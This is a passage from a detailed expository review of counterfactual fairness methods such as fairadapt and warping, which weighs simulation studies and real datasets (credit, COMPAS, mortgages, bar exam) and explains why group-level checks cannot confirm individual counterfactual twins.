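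In the simulation, the default forest was less accurate than a simple model of the correct form, even with 10,000 training cases. The simulation doesn't show which method would be more accurate if the relationships were irregular and nobody had supplied the right formula. Bothmann and colleagues call it an initial study and want follow-up work with other graphs and models.

### When the graph lacks an arrow

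When the causal graph lacks the arrow from gender to age, neither method adapts age. Part of the gap in credit risk arises through age, so some of the gap should remain even with perfect estimation. The gap fell from 0.172 to 0.056 with fairadapt and to 0.036 with warping.

fairadapt's distributions now failed the test in about nine runs out of ten for savings and risk. Yet the rank correlations did not fall. fairadapt's stayed at 0.82 and warping's rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Bothmann and colleagues put the rise down to stronger discrimination in this version, which makes the people who suffer from it easier to pick out. A high rank correlation is therefore no sign that the graph is right.

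The agreement in averages was much worse than before. By the same significance test, the average estimated difference among women matched the average true difference in only 7% of runs with warping and 0.6% with fairadapt. An analyst using this graph could rank many people roughly correctly but misjudge how much discrimination harms them.

This is only one kind of mistake. The simulation did not include a hidden common cause, a reversed arrow or a missing mediator.

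### How large is the error for one person?

*Privilege Scores* gives the most direct answer. A privilege score is a person's prediction in the real world minus their prediction in the fair world. Bothmann and colleagues simulated 50 datasets of 1,000 people, again with gender, age, loan amount, savings and credit risk, and predicted risk with a random forest. For each person, they computed the error of the estimated score, and they also computed a 90% interval by repeating the whole procedure on 100 resampled datasets.

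| | fairadapt, right graph | Warping, right graph | fairadapt, wrong graph | Warping, wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| Mean squared error | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Its square root | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Intervals that contain the true score | 97.7% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Average width of the interval | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

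With the right graph, the two methods were about equally accurate. Both were correct on average, and Bothmann and colleagues describe the mean squared error as low. But its square root, a typical error for one person, is about 10 percentage points. That is as large as the difference between the groups. In one simulated dataset, 78% of men and 68% of women were good risks. An estimated score of −0.10 for a woman is therefore compatible with no disadvantage, and the intervals, which are about 30 points wide, reflect this uncertainty. They contained the true score more often than the intended 90%, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

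Most of this error comes from the change of prediction model rather than from the adapted features. The score has one contribution for each feature that gender affects, plus an intercept for the change from the real-world model to the fair-world model. For fairadapt, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the contribution of loan amount and 0.001 for savings, but 0.010 for the part of the intercept that varies between people. Two random forests, each trained on about 670 people, give quite different predictions for the same person. More data or a more stable predictor might reduce the error considerably without any change to fairadapt.

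#### Why the wrong-graph result is hard to read

The wrong graph again lacked the arrow from gender to age. Bothmann and colleagues conclude from the table that warping seems more robust to this mistake, because its bias stayed near zero while fairadapt's rose to 0.037. However, their detailed results suggest a different interpretation.

The contributions and the intercept add up to the score by definition, so their biases should add up to the bias of the score. With the right graph they do, apart from rounding. With the wrong graph they don't:

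| Bias with the wrong graph | fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, part common to everyone | −0.016 | −0.040 |
| Intercept, part that varies between people | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| Contribution of loan amount | −0.008 | −0.018 |
| Contribution of savings | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Sum of the four | −0.046 | −0.083 |
| Reported bias of the whole score | 0.037 | 0.001 |

The last two rows differ by about 0.083 for both methods, probably because the true score includes the effect of gender through age, which none of the four parts covers. If so, a method that got every part right would still miss the score by about 0.083. Warping's errors in the parts almost exactly cancelled this omission, which looks more like luck than robustness. fairadapt's errors in the parts were smaller and cancelled less of it.

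Fairadapt's intervals also contained the true value more often than warping's for each of the separate parts. For the common part of the intercept, they did so in 82% of cases, against only 31% for warping. For the part that varies between people, the figures were 92% and 73%, and for savings 94% and 80%.

The missing effect was also very large. In the published equations, the average age is about 22 for women and 49 for men. Only about one man in 60 is as young as the average woman, or roughly a dozen men in a file of 1,000 people. To estimate the male counterpart of a 22-year-old woman, a forest relies mostly on data from older men, while a regression formula can extend the trend to younger ages. Some of fairadapt's error in this test may therefore come from a shortage of comparable men, which would have made its estimates less accurate even with the right graph.

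### Tests that only look at groups

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, compared the same two methods on 25 simulated credit datasets, each with 10,000 people split evenly between the two groups. They trained boosted decision trees on each version of the data and measured the remaining gaps between the groups.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original data | True fair world | fairadapt | Warping |
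|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 17.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| False positive rate | 21.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| False negative rate | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

With equal groups and plenty of data, fairadapt had no visible disadvantage against warping at closing gaps. It came slightly closer to the true fair world on three of the four measures and tied on the fourth. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, was 0.886 with fairadapt, 0.893 with warping and 0.897 in the true fair world.

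Leininger and colleagues also proposed a check that doesn't require data from the true fair world, so analysts could use it on real data. They trained a series of models on the original data with an increasing penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions. A stronger penalty lowered the AUC on original test data but raised it on test data from the true fair world, because the outcome there is independent of the protected attribute. It also raised the AUC on test data adapted by either method, so Leininger and colleagues concluded that both methods had approximated the fair world.

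The conclusion holds only for groups, because checks of this kind cannot show whether a twin belongs to the right person. If the clerk from the start of this section shuffled the complete adapted records among the members of the disadvantaged group, the test data would contain the same records in a different order. Every figure in the table and every point on the penalty curves would stay the same.

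### The simulations for sequential transport

In 2026, Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested sequential transport with two continuous mediators, one categorical mediator and a yes-or-no outcome. They drew 400 people from one group and 200 from the other, and repeated this 200 times.

fairadapt took part, but only with an estimate of average effects and not with individual twins. The transport methods gave broadly similar results, and sequential transport varied slightly less from sample to sample than joint transport. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared the spread of the estimates and their agreement with a standard linear analysis. They did not report each method's distance from a true value, and methods that share an approach can agree and all be wrong.

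Their second simulation has known average effects. The outcome is

$$Y = 2X_1 - 1.5X_2 + 3A + \varepsilon,$$

and both features are on average 2 points higher when $A = 1$. The true average effect is therefore 1 through the features plus 3 directly, which makes 4. Fernandes Machado and colleagues estimated it with joint transport and with sequential transport in both possible orders, and the individual effects from all of these methods centred on about the right averages.

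The order strongly affected the estimates for individuals. For one person with $X_1 = -1.5$ and $X_2 = -1.4$, not far from the group average of −1 on both, the estimated total effect was 3.3 with $X_1$ first and 4.9 with $X_2$ first. For a more unusual person, with −2.4 and −3.8, the two estimates were 4.4 and 11.9. Both orders give a good estimate of the average effect, so checking the average would not reveal that one of the two individual estimates must be badly off.

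Errors can also cancel within an average. When Fernandes Machado and colleagues moved the groups further apart, the transport methods increasingly underestimated the direct effect. They also overestimated the effect through the features, so the estimated total effect stayed accurate. An analyst who reports only the total would not notice these errors, but they would mislead one who wants to know how much of a gap is direct discrimination.

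### How errors in a twin reach the prediction

Most users want the twin as an input to a predictor, so the effect of its error on the prediction matters more than the error's size. In the worked admission example, a predictor trained on adapted data predicts $\hat Y = E + T$ for every applicant. Suppose the adapted grades of a man's twin are 0.2 too high. The second round estimates his adapted test score from women with those grades. Because the average test score in this model rises by half a point per point of grades, his adapted test score is 0.1 too high even if the second round adds no error, and his prediction is 0.3 too high.

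In general, write $\tilde x$ for the estimated twin's features and $x^*$ for the true counterfactual ones. If the prediction changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features, then

$$|\hat Y(\tilde x) - \hat Y(x^*)| \le L\,\lVert \tilde x - x^* \rVert.$$

The left side is the unfairness towards this person, measured as the gap between the prediction he gets and the one he would have got as a woman. A predictor whose output changes less with its inputs keeps this gap small, but it also uses less of the information in them. In the extreme, a predictor that gives everyone the same score is perfectly fair but useless, because it ignores its inputs.

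Comparing men's and women's average predictions can miss individual errors that cancel out. If every man's adapted grades are 0.2 too high, the men's average prediction is 0.3 above the women's, and the comparison shows the error. If the grades are instead 0.2 too high for a random half of the men and 0.2 too low for the rest, the averages are equal, although every man's prediction is still off by 0.3.

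Yes-or-no decisions turn such small errors into large ones for a few people. Suppose the university admits everyone with a predicted score above 0, a cutoff that half of the women pass. With the errors spread evenly in both directions, it also admits half of the men, as demographic parity requires. But about 7% of the men get the opposite of the decision their true counterfactual would have produced, with half of them gaining a place and half losing one.

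The training data can also introduce errors, because the adapted outcomes serve as labels. Random label errors largely average out in a large training set, but errors shared by similar people remain. The predictor learns these and applies them to new applicants, including women, whose own records fairadapt never changed.

### Do the simulated people keep their ranks?

All these comparisons with a true individual counterfactual depend on how the simulation produces it. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues generated the real and the fair world from the same random seed, so that both would contain the same individuals. For loan amount, the gamma distribution has the same shape for men and women but a different scale. If the program uses the same standard draw in both worlds, a woman's amount in the fair world is her real amount multiplied by $e^{0.175}$, or about 1.19. Every woman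 then keeps her rank, so the simulated truth satisfies fairadapt's assumption that ranks are preserved.

The 2023 credit simulation and the one by Leininger and colleagues also used the same seed for both worlds. Their published equations allow the shape of the distribution to differ between the groups as well. A shared seed then preserves a person's rank only if the program also maps random numbers to values in the same order in both worlds. If it doesn't, some of the individual "errors" in these studies come from how the program paired the two worlds.

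Yes-or-no variables limit accuracy even when people keep their ranks. In one dataset from *Privilege Scores*, the savings variable equals 1 for 61% of women and 36% of men. Leaving age aside, 25 of every 61 women with a 1 would have a 0 in the fair world, and nothing in their records shows which ones. Always guessing 1 would be right for 59% of these women. fairadapt's random draw would match the truth for about 52%, even with perfectly estimated probabilities. More training data would not improve either figure.

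None of these studies deliberately let people's ranks change between worlds. A researcher could do so by giving each person two noise terms, one for each world, and choosing the correlation between them. By the calculation given earlier, at a correlation of 0.5 quantile matching would be no better than predicting the baseline group's average for everyone, even with a perfect graph and unlimited data. Such a simulation would measure how much error comes from wrongly assuming that ranks stay the same, but it could not show which correlation is right for real people.

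## What can real data show when the true counterfactual is never seen?

Real data can show whether fairadapt has closed a gap between groups and whether its results are stable. They cannot confirm a fair twin, so analysts rely on indirect checks:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap between groups | Whether predictions from adapted data still differ between the groups | Whether any twin belongs to the right person |
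| Predictive accuracy | How much useful information the adapted features retain | Whether the person would have had the predicted outcome in the other group |
| Agreement between methods | Whether a result depends on how one estimates the distributions | Whether the assumptions that the methods share are true |
| Stability under resampling | How much a result depends on the sample and on random draws | Errors that recur in every sample |
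| Plausibility of single twins | Whether some twins are impossible | Whether a believable twin is the true one |

### Group gaps and accuracy

Plečko and Meinshausen tested fairadapt on the Adult income data, after the subsampling described earlier, and on the COMPAS data. They split each dataset at random into 75% for training and 25% for testing, repeated this 20 times, and measured accuracy and the parity gap each time. They used no resolving variables and compared fairadapt with four alternatives:

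- an ordinary random forest
- a random forest without the protected attribute
- reweighing, which gives training records different weights depending on their group and outcome
- reductions, which looks for a weighted classifier whose unfairness stays within a chosen tolerance

On the Adult dataset, no method beat fairadapt on both accuracy and parity. On COMPAS, reweighing did slightly better than fairadapt, and the difference between fairadapt and reductions at the loosest tolerance was within the margin of error.

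These results are evidence only about group parity. Reweighing and reductions compute no individual counterfactuals, yet they did about as well as fairadapt on COMPAS. A method can therefore pass both tests without estimating anyone's counterfactual correctly.

Accuracy has a further problem, because it compares predictions with actual decisions. In 2022 mortgage data from Louisiana, lenders approved 71% of white applicants and 47% of non-white applicants. If they would have approved 71% of both groups in a fair world, a perfect forecast of that world would disagree with the actual decision for at least 24 in every 100 non-white applicants, and accuracy would count each disagreement as a mistake.

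Researchers can instead measure accuracy on adapted outcomes. Leininger and colleagues did this in 2025 with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, using fairadapt with race as the protected attribute. Lenders had approved 68% of the white applicants and 49% of the Black applicants, who made up only 5% of the data.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original data | After fairadapt |
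|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 10.9 | 1.0 |

AUC hardly changed, from 0.716 before adaptation to 0.712 after. But the second figure measures how well a model predicts outcomes that fairadapt produced. If those outcomes were systematically wrong, a model could learn the errors and still score well. Leininger and colleagues could fill in the row for the true fair world in their simulations, but had to write "unknown" there for the real data.

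### Two people and their fair twins

One COMPAS defendant was a non-white man aged 30 with 15 prior offences. His juvenile record included one felony and two offences in the "other" category. With white defendants as the baseline, fairadapt gives him a twin with 9 prior offences, no juvenile felony and the same two "other" juvenile offences.

Plečko and Meinshausen print the records of five such men, and all five have fewer prior offences after adaptation. That is what one would expect from matching ranks to a group with fewer offences on average, so it does little to support any of the individual figures. For the 9 to be right, all of the following would have to be true:

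- Race shares no hidden cause with the offence counts. Neighbourhood is an obvious candidate, since it is related to race and affects how often the police stop people.
- The man would have kept his rank on each juvenile count and on prior offences if he had been white.
- The forest estimated those ranks well. Few 30-year-olds in a file of 7,214 people can have had his exact juvenile record, so his rank depends heavily on whom the forest treats as similar.

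Even then, 9 may be only one of several possible answers, because offence counts are discrete and adapting them requires random draws. The counts also include only recorded offences, so a fall from 15 to 9 could mean that he would have committed fewer offences as a white man, or that the police would have caught him less often.

The salary example from the beginning, in which a male US government employee earns about $43,000 and his female twin about $36,200, needs even more assumptions. Another man in the data, aged 38, earns $99,000, and his female twin earns $82,000. Plečko and colleagues estimated these figures from data on 30,000 employees.

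Before it adapts his salary, fairadapt adapts his marital status, family size, number of children, education, level of English, weekly hours, weeks worked per year, occupation and industry, so the $36,200 is not an estimate of what a woman in his job would earn. The figure is right only if he would have kept his rank in all ten rounds, including the last one for salary, and would still have worked for the government. It also depends on the random seed, because variables such as marital status and occupation require random draws. A different seed could give him a twin with another occupation and another salary.

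Plečko and colleagues present the calculation as a hypothetical in which a government wants to correct its female employees' pay. But the calculation uses women as the baseline, so it changes only the men's salaries. The government would have to make men the baseline to find out how much more a particular woman should earn.

### Same data, different victims

If two methods give the same answer, that answer probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either one. Bothmann and colleagues applied fairadapt and residual-based warping to the German Credit data. Residual-based warping ranks people by their distance from a typical value. They used 800 of the 1,000 loans for training and the other 200 for testing. Men were the baseline, and both methods used the same causal graph.

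| | Warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in savings (normalised) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average change in loan amount (normalised) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Ages of the four most disadvantaged women | 20, 21, 22, 22 | 24, 26, 27, 37 |
| Increase in their predicted chance of being a good risk, in percentage points | 20 to 21 | 21 to 28 |
| Accuracy for men | 70% | 72% |
| Accuracy for women | 75% | 69% |

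Both methods changed savings the most, and both raised women's predictions on average while leaving men's about the same. But the four women who gained most under one method were not the four who gained most under the other.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. If the test set had about 62 women, in line with their share of the whole file, two random lists of four women would have no one in common about three-quarters of the time. Still, the lists are no evidence that the methods can agree on who suffers most.

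The random draws probably explain part of the difference. All eight women had small savings, and none of their twins did. In fairadapt, a random draw determines which of several similar women get a twin with larger savings, so a new seed could put other women at the top of the list.

The accuracy figures don't show which method is better. Bothmann and colleagues point out that the two models describe different worlds, and with about 62 women in the test set, the gap between 69% and 75% is about four people. Of the five group comparisons also used in their simulation, the ordinary model passed one, fairadapt four and warping five. The ordinary model passed three when gender was left out.

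### Mortgages and law students

*Privilege Scores* (2025) repeats the comparison on much larger datasets. A negative privilege score indicates a real-world disadvantage. The mortgage data cover 2022 applications in three places, with loan approval as the outcome. The paper describes its other analysis as a study of college admissions, but the outcome is whether each of 22,407 law students passed the bar exam.

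The table shows the scores of non-white mortgage applicants and Black law students:

| | Average, warping | Average, fairadapt | Middle 90%, warping | Middle 90%, fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana mortgages | −0.249 | −0.243 | −0.815 to 0.037 | −0.451 to −0.058 |
| Wisconsin mortgages | −0.102 | −0.109 | −0.446 to 0.015 | −0.241 to 0.012 |
| New York County mortgages | −0.039 | −0.037 | −0.177 to 0.019 | −0.196 to 0.041 |
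| Law students | −0.149 | −0.159 | −0.403 to 0.006 | −0.402 to −0.020 |

The methods give almost the same averages everywhere. For the law students, they also attribute similar amounts of the average to the admission test, the LSAT (−0.111 with warping and −0.115 with fairadapt).

In Louisiana, however, the two methods give very different individual scores. The scores from warping span a range more than twice as wide as those from fairadapt. Under warping, more than 5% of non-white applicants come out as privileged, whereas under fairadapt at least 95% of them have a clear disadvantage. The six most privileged people under fairadapt are all non-white women, but the six most privileged under warping include no non-white women.

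Those six women had each applied for a home loan recorded as $5,000. fairadapt gave each of them a twin with a $25,000 loan for another purpose, which lowered the predicted chance of approval from 70% to 46%. The data cannot show whether this is a real advantage or an artefact of the adaptation.

The Louisiana results also show how the random draws affect individual estimates. Four non-white women had identical records, with a $145,000 home loan and a high debt ratio. Two got a twin with a home loan and a predicted approval chance of 83%, while the other two got a twin with a loan for another purpose and a chance of 86%. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from the random draws.

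Looking at single twins can at least expose some bad estimates. In New York, warping turned one applicant's $15,000 loan into −$84,770. In Louisiana, it gave a woman with an 18% chance of approval a twin with a 100% chance. Part of the reason may be that warping turned her loan purpose, a yes-or-no variable, into 0.24. White applicants only have values of 0 and 1, so a model trained on warped data could use the fractions to recognise non-white applicants. fairadapt avoids both problems here because its default forest stays within the baseline group's range of values and its draws produce whole categories, but this also makes its twins look realistic even when they are wrong.

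All of these studies analyze existing data. None of the lenders, courts or law schools in the data used a counterfactual twin to decide a case.

### How much would the answer change in another run?

fairadapt's results can vary for two reasons, and the package's function `fairadaptBoot()` lets users examine either or both.

**Finite samples.** A different sample of defendants would give different estimates of the distributions and a different predictor. The function simulates this with the bootstrap. It draws records at random with replacement from the training data, then repeats the adaptation on the new sample. This uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows.

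The value of a discrete variable doesn't determine a person's exact quantile, so fairadapt draws the quantile at random and can give the same person a different counterfactual twin each time. This uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data.

Plečko and colleagues demonstrate the function on COMPAS, with 6,000 training records, 1,214 test records and 50 repetitions for each source of uncertainty. In each repetition, a random forest predicts reoffending from the adapted test records. They then compare the repetitions in four ways:

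- **Who is above a given risk threshold.** They divide the number of people above the threshold in both of two repetitions by the number above it in at least one. If each repetition selects 100 people and 80 are the same, the result is 80/120, or 0.67.
- **Whether two people stay in the same order.** If one person has the higher predicted risk in 80% of repetitions, two repetitions chosen at random agree on the order with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.
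- **How many pairs change order.** This is the share of all pairs of people whose order differs between two repetitions.
- **How much one person's prediction varies.** They take the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the person's 50 predictions. Their plot labels this a 95% confidence interval, but it covers only the middle 90%, and with 50 repetitions just two or three predictions lie beyond each end.

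An agency would mostly care about the first three, since they concern the stability of its decisions as a whole, while a defendant would care about the last.

The demonstration does not fully separate the two sources of uncertainty. In the published code, both sets of predictions come from the same 50 forests, each trained on a different bootstrap sample. The results labelled as quantile uncertainty therefore include variation from the predictor as well as from the random draws.

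Averaging a defendant's predictions over the repetitions would give steadier results, but Plečko and colleagues advise against it because the averages might not satisfy the fairness criterion.

### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Every repetition uses the same causal graph and assumes that people keep their ranks. If the graph or the assumption is wrong, the same error affects every repetition and does not increase the spread between them.

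In the earlier example with two models, fairadapt estimates that a man with a score of 1.9 would have scored about 0.9 as a woman, and the bootstrap interval narrows around 0.9 as the sample grows. If ranks are in fact reversed, the true answer is 0.1, and more data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

Resampling also doesn't correct the error from an undeclared hidden cause. In the coaching example, resampling the applicants would produce an interval around the wrong final score of 8, because each new sample would contain the same unmeasured coaching.

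Bothmann and colleagues also use the bootstrap for their privilege scores and show that the estimated score is right on average if the prediction models are unbiased and the adapted data match the fair world. Their procedure could include a search for the causal graph in each repetition, so that uncertainty about the arrows would widen the interval. The interval would then reflect uncertainty only among the graphs that the search considers. An algorithm that assumes no hidden causes would leave them out every time, and the rank assumption would still be the same in every repetition.

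This matters if someone uses such an interval to decide a case. In a fictional example from the same paper, a law school rejects Bell, a woman of colour. She appeals with a privilege score of −0.2 and a 99% interval from −0.3 to −0.13, and the school admits her because this is below its threshold. The interval means that other samples of students would probably have given her a similar score. How much better her chances would have been in a fair world also depends on the graph and on whether she would have kept her rank, so the school can't be 99% sure of that.
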